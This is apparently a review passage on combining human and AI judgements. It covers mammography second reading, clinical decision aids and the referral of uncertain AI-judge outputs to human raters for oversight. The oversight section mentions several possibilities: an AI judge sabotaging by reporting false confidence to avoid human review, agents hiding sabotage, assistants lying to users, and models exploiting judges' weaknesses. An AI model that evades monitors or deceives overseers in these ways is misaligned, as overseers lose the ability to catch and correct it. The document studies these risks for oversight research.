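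For each exam, the researchers randomly chose whether the marks came from the AI or a radiologist, and whether to tell the second reader which. The marks were boxes that looked the same from either source. Second readers always saw them, so the experiment tests the effect of knowing the source but can't show how readers would have done without marks.

The researchers counted each breast separately, which gives 1,760 second readings.

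| What the first reader did | Second reader right | Second reader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer (52 readings) | 20 | 32 |
| Flagged a cancer (316) | 303 | 13 |
| Flagged a healthy breast (394) | 193 | 201 |
| Cleared a healthy breast (998) | 943 | 55 |

The second reader missed a cancer in 45 readings. She missed 62% of the cancers that the first reader had missed, but only 4% of those the first reader had flagged. Both readers missed the cancer in 32 readings, compared with about 6 if their errors had been independent. The error correlation is about 0.61, which is close to the Norwegian figure and higher than in Korea, Melbourne or Istanbul, where the AI and the radiologists worked separately. Some of these cancers were probably hard for everyone. In other cases, the absence of a box may have reassured the second reader. Measuring how much each explanation contributes would require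 a group to read the same images without marks.

In the other 13 readings, the AI had marked the cancer and the second reader dismissed the mark. The reader knew the mark came from the AI in 7 of these readings and did not know in the other 6, so the label doesn't seem to explain the dismissals. But second readers dismissed none of the correct marks that radiologists had made. The dismissed cancers were mostly small or subtle, with a median size of 11 mm, and the AI raised nearly twice as many false alarms as the radiologists did. A false mark elsewhere on the exam may have made a correct one less believable.

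These dismissals lowered sensitivity. The researchers had set the AI's cut-off to find about as many cancers as the human first readers did. After the second reading, sensitivity was 90.7% when a radiologist had read first and 85.2% when the AI had. Without the 13 dismissals, sensitivity with the AI reading first would have been about 92%.

Disclosure did seem to help second readers correct errors in general. Sossavi and colleagues report a correction rate of 19.1% when the second reader knew who had made the marks and 13.6% when she didn't. They define this rate as the share of the first reader's errors that she corrected, but that cannot be right because their table shows 213 corrections of 446 errors, or 48%. Their percentages and test result fit 84 corrections in 440 readings with disclosure and 60 in 440 without, so they probably divided by readings instead of errors. The table also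 contains more first-reader false alarms than their published error rates would produce. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. In their statistical model, disclosure raised the odds of a correct final decision by about 40%.

Among first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the marks came from the AI. Most of this advantage came from second readers removing the AI's false alarms. They were best at correcting mistakes that looked least like cancer, rejecting 63% of the AI's boxes around large, harmless calcifications but only 21% of those around harmless masses.

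The readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison and knew in advance how well the AI performed. They were probably also more suspicious than in routine work because the set contained so many cancers. At least one author is from Hera-MI, the software's maker.

### Eight patterns of reliance

Campagner and colleagues describe how advice changes decisions by recording whether the person's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision are each right or wrong. This gives eight patterns, shown here with counts from two of their studies.

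| First judgement | AI | Final decision | What the person did | Knee scans | Bowel lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Kept an answer both had right | 947 | 6,464 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Abandoned an answer both had right | 11 | 173 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rightly overruled the AI | 202 | 954 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Adopted the AI's mistake | 21 | 540 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted the AI's correction | 46 | 827 |
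| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrongly overruled the AI | 238 | 251 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Found a new, right answer | 1 | 245 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Stayed wrong along with the AI | 82 | 1,126 |

If people keep every answer on which they and the AI agree, the two together do better than either alone when two conditions hold. The first, "human correction", is that people rightly overrule the AI more often than they wrongly overrule it. The second, "algorithmic correction", is that people accept the AI's corrections more often than they adopt its mistakes.

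Real doctors sometimes change an answer that they and the AI share. They can then beat both the AI and their own unaided results only if each kind of correction succeeds by a margin larger than the net loss from these changes. In a small study of spinal X-rays, orthopaedists abandoned 16 answers that both they and the AI had right and found 10 right answers that both had missed, a net loss of 6. The margins were 36 for human correction and 33 for algorithmic correction, so the orthopaedists still did better than the AI and better than they had done alone.

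The counts also show how doctors behaved when they and the AI disagreed.

| Study | Accuracy: doctors first, AI, final | Right answers kept when the AI was wrong | AI's right answers adopted when the doctor was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76%, 80%, 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart tracings | 59%, 70%, 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73%, 83%, 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78%, 81%, 80% | 85% | 34% |
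| Ulcerative colitis | 83%, 80%, 84% | 78% | 34% |
| Bowel lesions | 77%, 73%, 80% | 64% | 77% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79%, 78%, 88% | 90% | 81% |

Seeing the AI's answer improved doctors' accuracy in all seven studies. In the first four, however, the AI alone would have been more accurate than the doctors who saw its answer. These were the only studies in which the AI was more accurate than the doctors working alone, and human correction failed in all four. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a highly accurate AI makes people less willing to correct it.

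Their data don't support that explanation. In the four failures, doctors kept 85% to 91% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, so they had hardly stopped correcting it. They failed because they kept too many wrong answers, accepting only 16% to 41% of the AI's corrections. In the knee study, accepting 37 more corrections would have satisfied the condition. Doctors gave up right answers most readily in the bowel-lesion study, where the AI was least accurate relative to them.

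Part of the pattern is arithmetic. A more accurate AI leaves people fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to overrule, so human correction can fail even if people's behaviour stays the same.

A trap could still exist under other conditions. In all seven studies, doctors gave a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, which may have made them stick to their first judgement. Five of the seven also used a simulated AI. A fair test would give the same doctors the same cases with AIs of different accuracy, and show the AI's answer from the start for some of the cases.

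### Counting the same evidence twice

A reader can also make mistakes by treating the AI's agreement as new evidence when both relied on the same image features. This error, called correlation neglect, is central to Amin and colleagues' Bayesian framework. The German data on 115 women with cancer and 15,241 without a diagnosis show how large the error can be.

| Exams flagged | Women with cancer | Women without | Chance of cancer |
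|---|---|---|---|
| By the radiologists | 105 | 1,298 | 7.5% |
| By the AI | 102 | 1,121 | 8.3% |
| By both, if their flags were independent | 93 | 95 | 49% |
| By both, as observed | 92 | 270 | 25% |

The third row treats the flags as independent among women with the same true diagnosis. The radiologists flagged 91.3% of the cancers and the AI 88.7%, so both would flag 81%, or 93 cancers. The radiologists flagged 8.5% of the healthy women and the AI 7.4%, so both would flag 0.6%, or 95 women. Both actually flagged 270 healthy women, presumably because the same harmless features lead both to flag a woman. A radiologist who ignored this overlap would think that a woman flagged by both had an even chance of cancer, when the true chance was one in four.

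Amin and colleagues work out when such double-counting makes advice harmful. In their model, a person estimates an unknown number, and the precision of a piece of information is 1 divided by its variance. Let q₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, q_H that of the person's own information and q_A that of the AI's. Let λ be the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If she treats the AI as independent, her expected squared error is

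1/T + 2λq_A/T², where T = q₀ + q_H + q_A

The first term would be her error if the AI's information were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. When all three precisions are 1, the AI is as good as she is. With λ at 0.85, her expected error is then 0.52, compared with 0.50 without the AI and 0.48 if she allowed for the overlap correctly. In this model, the AI's advice always reduces her expected error if λ is below one half, but a weak AI increases it if λ is above one half.

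The best evidence that doctors make this mistake comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their average performance. It helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. (The researchers measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.)

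In the model that best fitted their answers, the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's advice too little weight relative to their own information, and they treated the two as independent when they overlapped. The first mistake wastes some of the advice's value, but only the second can by itself make the advice harmful.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two mistakes can partly cancel out in yes-or-no decisions. If a person ignores the overlap and multiplies the AI's evidence by a trust weight β, a weak AI harms her only when λ is above 1 − β/2. At full trust (β = 1), the limit is again 0.5. Kong and colleagues estimated β at 0.285 for 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help, which would put the limit at about 0.86.

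People with such low trust are less likely to double-count evidence, but they also miss out on good advice. Kong and colleagues calculate that the right amount of trust would have added 2.6 percentage points to accuracy with GPT-4o, the stronger of two chatbots, and almost nothing with the weaker one. These data had too little overlap to measure correlation neglect well. Based on the model, though, training radiologists to trust an AI more could backfire if they don't also learn how much of its evidence they already have.

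### Hiding, delaying or showing the answer

Hiding the AI's answer on referred cases stops readers from copying its mistakes or counting shared evidence twice, but they also lose any information the answer would have given them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) measured this loss in an online fact-checking experiment, where the AI settled the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest. Overall accuracy was 74.7% when people didn't see the AI's assessment and 74.9% when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

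Hiding the AI's assessment reduces accuracy so little here because an assessment the AI is unsure of contains little information. When people judged every statement, including those on which the AI was confident, showing its assessment raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. With the assessment shown, they also spent about 45 seconds on each statement instead of 48 and were less likely to look anything up.

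A reader who can't see the AI's answer may still know that the AI deferred the case to her, so hiding the answer isn't the same as having her work without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the effect of this knowledge on 259 hospital clinicians choosing treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. Some clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. For others, the software hid the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to them. The results below cover only the decisions for which the software would hide the prediction.

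| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken a hidden prediction to mean that the condition was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not. They may also have concentrated on the causes whose predictions were still visible. Missed treatments increased by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the researchers didn't design the study to compare these groups. All the clinicians judged the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the increase.

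The message can have the opposite effect. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports an experiment on wildlife conservation data in which people became more accurate when they learned that the AI had deferred to them but didn't see its answer. The AI's input in that task was either fully visible or hidden, which resembles a referred mammogram more closely than the hospital task does. A programme should still test its own wording, and it can't hide all of the AI's judgments from its readers. For instance, the "normal" tags that Eisemann and colleagues describe were visible before anyone had read the exam.

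Showing a reader the AI's answer only after her first judgement, as the German safety net does, lets her find what she has missed without influencing her first look. But she may defend the opinion she has already recorded. Under this arrangement, doctors in the seven clinical studies accepted between 16% and 81% of the AI's corrections. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes a similar design, in which trainee radiologists reassess mammograms with AI while seeing their own earlier ratings. The researchers warn that the results will reflect anchoring to those ratings and not an independent reading. A second look also takes time, which a programme can limit by sending alerts only for the highest scores.

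The AI has the most influence when readers see its answer from the start. Its marks probably helped radiologists find more cancers in the Swedish and Spanish trials. But readers may also search unmarked areas less carefully, and an AI error can influence them before they have formed their own judgement.

Showing the AI's answer before the reader decides also leaves no record of what the reader would have decided alone, which the programme needs to set and check its referral rule. Hiding or delaying the answer preserves that record for every exam a person reads.

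When the AI is unsure about an exam, hiding its answer therefore seems better, since this loses little accuracy and keeps the radiologist's judgement separate from the AI's. On high-scoring exams the AI's answer is more informative, and a delayed alert keeps most of the benefit if radiologists are willing to change their minds. A programme that prefers to show marks from the start could still hide them on a small random sample of exams to measure how much its radiologists' errors have come to follow the AI's.

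## Referring AI answers and behaviour to human checkers

AI companies have far more output to check than people can read. They need to know whether a chatbot's answer is true, which of two replies is better, and whether an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) has done something harmful. They use these judgements to train and test models and to monitor them in use. Language models can act as judges and are often more accurate than paid raters. But an AI judge may have the same blind spots as the model it checks, and a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

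One proposed solution is decision referral, in which a model judges most of the outputs and people judge those on which it is unsure. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) call this hybridisation in *Human-AI Complementarity* and present it as a form of "amplified oversight", the use of AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems that outperform human experts.

Overseeing AI differs from breast screening in two ways. First, an AI judge that worked against its developers could report high confidence in certain cases to stop them being referred to people, whereas software that reads mammograms has no incentive to give a wrong score. Jain and colleagues mention such sabotage as a reason not to trust AI judges fully. Second, a missed deception may never come to light, while a missed cancer eventually causes symptoms. Developers therefore can't count shared misses as screening programmes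 do with interval cancers, and experiments have to use items whose right answers are already known.

### Three experiments with a common design

Rishub Jain led three such experiments, the first at Google DeepMind and the other two through a research mentorship programme. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) extended the first experiment to many kinds of question in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, and Shi and colleagues then focused on safety-related tasks.

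In each experiment, a model answers every item several times, and its most common answer is used as the AI's answer. Its confidence is either the share of its answers that agree or an estimate that the model itself outputs. Paid raters from the online platform Prolific judge the same items without seeing the AI's answers, and their most common answer is used as the human answer. Each item usually has three to six raters, few of whom are specialists in the subject.

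The researchers then calculate what the accuracy would have been if the human answer had replaced the AI's wherever a referral rule called for it. As in the German mammography simulation, nobody worked under a referral scheme while giving these answers. In further rounds, other raters judged items with some form of AI help.

### Fact-checking, where referral worked

Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters had judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, quote evidence and reach a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that agreed.

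The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the human committees on 80.6%. Using the human verdict wherever the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower raised accuracy to 89.3%, a gain unlikely to be due to chance.

| Sentences | AI right | People right |
|---|---|---|
| 280 referred to people | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| 1,638 decided by the AI | about 92% | about 82% |
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

People did better than the AI on the referred sentences, and the AI did better on the rest, so combining them this way beats using either alone. The referred sentences were harder for people too, but their accuracy fell by much less than the AI's.

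The net gain was about 30 correct verdicts. At an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence and about 25 ratings an hour, the 280 referred sentences would take around 61 hours of human work, or two hours for each extra correct verdict. The actual total may be higher, since difficult sentences probably take longer to rate.

The researchers chose the cut-off of 0.62 because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the result slightly overstates how well the scheme works. But a range of cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, and 0.62 worked again when the researchers later collected new human judgements of the same sentences.

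They also tested nine ways of helping the raters with the referred sentences. Showing only the AI's search results and the passages it had quoted from web pages worked better than showing everything it had produced. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters. The figure of 45% follows from the other results in its row.

| What the rater saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All referred sentences |
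|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and the AI's verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they gained 15 points where the AI was right but lost about 16 where it was wrong. When they saw only the evidence, they gained 8 points where the AI was right and lost nothing where it was wrong. Showing them two opposing AI arguments, a simple form of debate, did not help them in either case. Raters may have ignored the arguments, which were very long.

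The referral scheme reached 91.3% in a larger round where raters were helped only with evidence. Jain and colleagues attribute the gain over the 89.3% from unassisted raters to this help, but practice probably explains part of it, because the 89.3% came from the first round and the larger round was open to everyone who had taken part before. In a later round with practised raters, referral reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the evidence, which is practically no difference. Showing these raters the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered their individual accuracy on the referred sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

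The evidence for referral is stronger than the evidence for the help. Referral beat both the AI alone and the people alone in each round that allowed the comparison, while the help made a clear difference only for less practised raters.

### Questions that were hard for everyone

Xu and colleagues tested whether this success extended beyond fact-checking. They collected 1,886 items from nine existing sources, including factual questions, long texts, reasoning puzzles, expert-level science and transcripts of AI assistants that might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answered each item 20 times, and 420 raters supplied the human answers. The researchers left 300 simple factual questions out of the referral test because the AI got more than 98% of them right. They used 40% of the remaining items to set the referral rules and the other 952 to test them.

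The AI got 68.9% of the test items right and people got 49.9%. The best referral rule reached 69.3%, four more right answers than the AI alone. It sent people 9 items that they got right and the AI got wrong, so it must also have replaced about 5 right AI answers with wrong human ones. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 5 would occur about two times in five. Xu and colleagues put their chance of detecting a gain this small at 5.4%, barely above the test's 5% false positive rate. They had planned the experiment for a gain as large as the one in the first experiment.

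Only people were right on 85 items (8.9%), and only the AI was right on 266. A perfect referral rule would therefore have reached 77.8% accuracy. When exactly one side was right, people were right only about a quarter of the time, so a rule that referred these disagreements carelessly would have added many more errors than it corrected.

The rule found so few of the 85 items because low confidence mostly identified questions that people couldn't answer either. The AI's average confidence, adjusted to match its real accuracy, was 0.81 when both the AI and people were right, 0.65 when only people were right and 0.52 when both were wrong, so the items most worth referring, those only people got right, were in the middle of the scale. On 122 test items where the AI was least confident compared with other items of the same kind, it got 37.7% right and the human committees got 35.2%. In the fact-checking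 experiment, by contrast, people had been 11 points better than the AI on the items it was least sure about.

Even the best single confidence cut-off, chosen using the test answers, would have reached only 69.5%. As in the similar upper-bound test on tuberculosis X-rays, this shows that the confidence score was a poor guide to whether the AI or the person would be right. It doesn't rule out a benefit from human checkers.

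Only factual questions that call for a web search gave a result clearly similar to the first experiment's. Referral raised accuracy on these from 86.7% to 88.3%, close to the gain that Jain and colleagues found, but this amounts to only three more correct answers out of 180.

### When confidence carries no information

The results were worst on the deception items, where the raters and the AI read a transcript and said whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. In some transcripts, an agent might be carrying out hidden sabotage during office work. In others, an assistant might be lying to a user or steering them towards a hidden goal.

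The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Across the benchmark, the best confidence measure scored 0.81. On the deception items, every measure scored close to 0.50, which is chance level.

If a model's confidence is too high everywhere but still higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a developer can rescale it and choose a useful cut-off. Recalibration doesn't help when right and wrong answers have the same distribution of confidence, because any cut-off then sends the same proportion of each to human checkers.

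The main cause was the sabotage transcripts, on which the AI was wrong about 40% of the time while remaining confident. This may be partly because of how the transcripts were labelled. Xu and colleagues counted a transcript as deceptive if the agent completed its harmful side task, and as innocent if it completed only its legitimate one. If an agent attempted sabotage and failed, its transcript would therefore count as innocent, and a judge who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong. Confidence can't predict well which answers are right if the labels are partly arbitrary.

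A later test suggests that right and wrong answers to deception items can be told apart to some extent. Shi and colleagues trained an add-on for a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to estimate from the model's reasoning whether its answers were right. On two of the three kinds of deception item, the add-on's AUROC averaged 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the agreement among five of the model's answers. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.50, because a different model answered the questions.

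### People as accurate as the AI, but wrong elsewhere

Shi and colleagues chose safety-related tasks on which people and models were about equally good, which gave referral a better chance of helping. They collected 3,957 items in eight sets, covering factual and cultural questions, reasoning puzzles, bias, choices between two chatbot replies, plans for household robots, and transcripts with possible lies or sabotage. The study used 416 raters, with three per item in each condition. The main comparison is with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash was a second AI judge.

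People were right on 62.5% of the items and Sonnet on 65.3%. The table compares these results with those of Xu and colleagues. The last row is for raters who saw Sonnet's suggested answers. The figures in that row, and the error correlations φ in all three rows, are calculated from the published percentages.

| Experiment | Both right | Only people right | Only AI right | Both wrong | φ | Ceiling |
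|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, no help | 41.0% | 8.9% | 27.9% | 22.2% | 0.28 | 77.8% |
| Shi and colleagues, no help | 49.8% | 12.7% | 15.5% | 22.0% | 0.39 | 78.0% |
| Shi and colleagues, suggestions shown | 54.6% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 27.6% | 0.62 | 72.4% |

The two experiments failed in somewhat different ways. In the first row, people's errors overlapped less with the AI's than in any of the screening data, but people made so many errors that they seldom supplied a right answer the AI lacked. In the second row, people had more to add and were right in 45% of the disagreements where one side was right, but the rules failed to pick out those cases. The difference is one of degree, because the ceilings are almost identical and the rules that Xu and colleagues tested also captured only 0.4 of the 8.9 points available.

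Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of item set, confidence measure, adjustment and human-AI pairing. For each, they used the test results to pick the best referral rule, which should favour the rules. Even so, the chosen rules were on average 0.3 points less accurate than either the AI alone or the humans alone, whichever was better.

That average comes from a demanding comparison, because the better side may be the people for one kind of item and the AI for another, and a developer might not know this in advance. On all 3,163 items not used to set the rules, however, one simple rule reached 67.9%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet and 64.6% for people. The rule takes whichever answer has more agreement behind it, among the three raters or among five answers from the AI. Its gain over Sonnet is statistically significant, but it is only 0.9 of a possible 12.1 points.

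Factual questions again gained the most with this rule, at 4.6 points. They are also the kind of question that a person with a search engine can answer correctly when the AI gets it wrong.

On the safety and deception tasks, the rules missed many errors that people would have corrected, because the AI was confident in its wrong answers. People rightly refused 39 unsafe robot plans that Sonnet accepted in all five of its answers. A rule that refers only uncertain items leaves all 39 with the AI. To learn how common such errors are, a developer would have to send people some items on which the AI is confident.

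Another approach is to refer items by type. Xu and colleagues noticed that people were better at recognising attempts to win a user's trust, while GPT-5-mini was better at technical threats. Shi and colleagues turned such patterns into written instructions for another model, which read each question and chose who should answer it. Averaged over the eight sets, the resulting answers were 1.1 points less accurate than the AI's alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Patterns from one collection of tasks evidently did not transfer well to another.

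### Why a second model is a weaker check

A developer could refer uncertain items to another model instead of people, which would be much cheaper. Gemini and people were about equally accurate on the held-out items, at 64.9% and 64.6%. But the error correlation between Sonnet and Gemini was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and the models. A perfect rule for choosing between Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would reach 74.9% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for choosing between Sonnet's and people's.

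Other research also finds that models tend to fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, and the amount of shared error varies between sets of questions. The correlation reflects how far each forecast is off, so it isn't directly comparable with the φ of 0.60.

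Using models from different companies may help a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between models that are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that errors become more similar as models become more capable, even after accounting for the agreement that higher accuracy alone produces. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), AI judges built for making decisions erred on the same cases as ordinary language models, so passing cases from one type to the other gained little.

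These findings strengthen the case for human checkers, but only for those who judge independently. When the raters saw Sonnet's suggestions, the correlation between their errors and Sonnet's rose to about 0.62 (last row of the table above), so their errors were about as similar to Sonnet's as Gemini's were.

### Help that removes the corrections

In that condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason but without Sonnet's confidence. The human committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on items that Sonnet got right. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would not notice that people had stopped catching nearly half of the errors they used to catch.

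The second kind of help used Gemini to split a task into smaller questions. Gemini filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on items that Gemini itself got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Raters often had little left to do. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers, so the raters were mostly reviewing its work.

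Giving raters a list of candidate answers did not protect them from Sonnet's mistakes. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time when judging possible lies and 16% when choosing between chatbot replies. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they probably found its reasons for the wrong answer more persuasive.

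Xu and colleagues had found a milder effect with two suggestions. On the items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, individual raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% when the model was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. The suggestions made people more accurate, but not clearly better at correcting the AI.

The size of the fall that Shi and colleagues report is uncertain. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of randomly assigning people to them. All the unassisted judgements of the robot plans came from only 11 people, so a few unusually careful raters could have affected that comparison. The assistants had no web search, although the AI judges did for factual and cultural questions. Accuracy on the factual questions fell by 26 points with Sonnet's suggestions, and better suggestions might have lowered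 it less.

Still, the pattern is consistent with the fact-checking experiment, where raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts also corrected fewer of its errors. Showing raters evidence without a verdict avoided that loss. Shi and colleagues recommend this as a starting point but did not test it on their safety tasks.

### How much of the ceiling is luck?

The ceilings of about 78% probably overstate the wasted opportunity, because they include lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a person guessing at random would be right in about half the cases the AI gets wrong. Under a perfect referral rule, each of those lucky guesses counts as a useful correction, but no real rule could predict which guesses will be right.

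The largest apparent opportunity for referral, in the sabotage transcripts that Xu and colleagues used, may be mostly due to chance. A perfect referral rule would raise accuracy from 57.8% to 79.7%, because the AI was wrong on 27 of the 64 test transcripts and people were right on 14 of those. Random guessing would be expected to get 13 or 14 of the 27 right. People were right on only 42% of the transcripts overall, so there is little reason to think that they had spotted something the AI had missed.

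The same comparison can be made for four of the eight sets that Shi and colleagues used, in which every item has two possible answers.

| Kind of item | Share of Sonnet's errors that people got right | Share a coin would get right |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two replies | 36% | 50% |
| Is the message deceptive? | 28% | 50% |
| Should the robot carry out the task? | 46% | 50% |
| Is the agent's behaviour suspicious? | 51% | 50% |

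A coin would offer as much "complementarity" as people, or more, if we measure it by the share of items they get right and Sonnet gets wrong. That share alone therefore doesn't show that people knew something the AI didn't. People were still right far more often than a coin on the items Sonnet also got right, and they had strengths within some sets, such as refusing unsafe robot tasks.

Raters are much less likely to guess correctly on the factual questions, where they have to supply an answer, or on the cultural questions, where they mark four statements as true or false. People correctly answered about 53% of the factual questions that Sonnet got wrong, and 40% of the cultural ones. The simple agreement rule gained significantly over Sonnet only in these two sets, so referral seems to work best where people can find the answer.

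Wrong labels can inflate the ceiling too. Shi and colleagues accepted sets in which at least 90% of the labels were correct. If the AI is right but the label is wrong, a person who gives the same wrong answer as the label counts as having corrected the AI. Even a few such cases per hundred items would matter, because the items that only the human got right make up just 12.7% of the total.

### What experts and stronger models might change

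Lay raters were poorly suited to some of these tasks. They scored 44.3% on the expert-level science questions, and even that overstates their ability, because the right answer was always the first option and people chose that option unusually often. On an even harder set of academic questions, they scored 12.5%. Specialists would presumably correct many more of the AI's errors on such questions. Their time is expensive, but a referral scheme needs it for only part of the work, which was about 15% of the sentences in the fact-checking experiment.

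In that experiment, the raters' individual accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% as they gained practice, but the accuracy of the whole scheme rose only from 89.3% to 90.3%. The AI still decided most of the sentences, so better raters could improve only a small part of the result. Skilled raters would help more where the AI refers more items or where lay people do little better than guess.

Jain and colleagues argue that people will always have an advantage on questions about human preferences, because people define the right answer. This is true of the person whose preference is in question, but perhaps not of a stranger paid to judge it. When Shi and colleagues asked raters and Sonnet which of two replies a user had preferred, the raters agreed with the user 46% of the time and Sonnet 53%. The raters had not seen the earlier conversation, so they may have missed the user's reasons.

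All the AI judges in these experiments are weaker than the best models of December 2026, and a stronger judge leaves fewer errors for people to correct. If a model got 90% of the items in the third experiment right and people still corrected 36.7% of its errors, a perfect rule would gain 3.7 points instead of 12.7. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the remaining errors would tend to be the hard ones.

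The selection of items hides some of this change. Shi and colleagues kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, so their results describe tasks on which AI still often fails. They rejected others, including a test of finding flaws planted in code, because AI was already nearly perfect at them. A developer who applied referral to a model's ordinary output would find that people could help with a much smaller share of items. Jain and colleagues used sentences that are closer to ordinary output, though they come from a chatbot of 2023 and 2024.

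Developers will also give stronger models harder work, so the judges' error rates on the newest tasks may stay high. Human checkers may struggle with these tasks too, as they did with the questions GPT-5-mini found hardest. Shi and colleagues suggest having the AI produce evidence, tests or smaller steps that people can verify, so that checkers can assess answers they could not have produced themselves. The fact-checking result offers some support for this, but checking a quotation is much easier than checking whether a long series of actions conceals sabotage.
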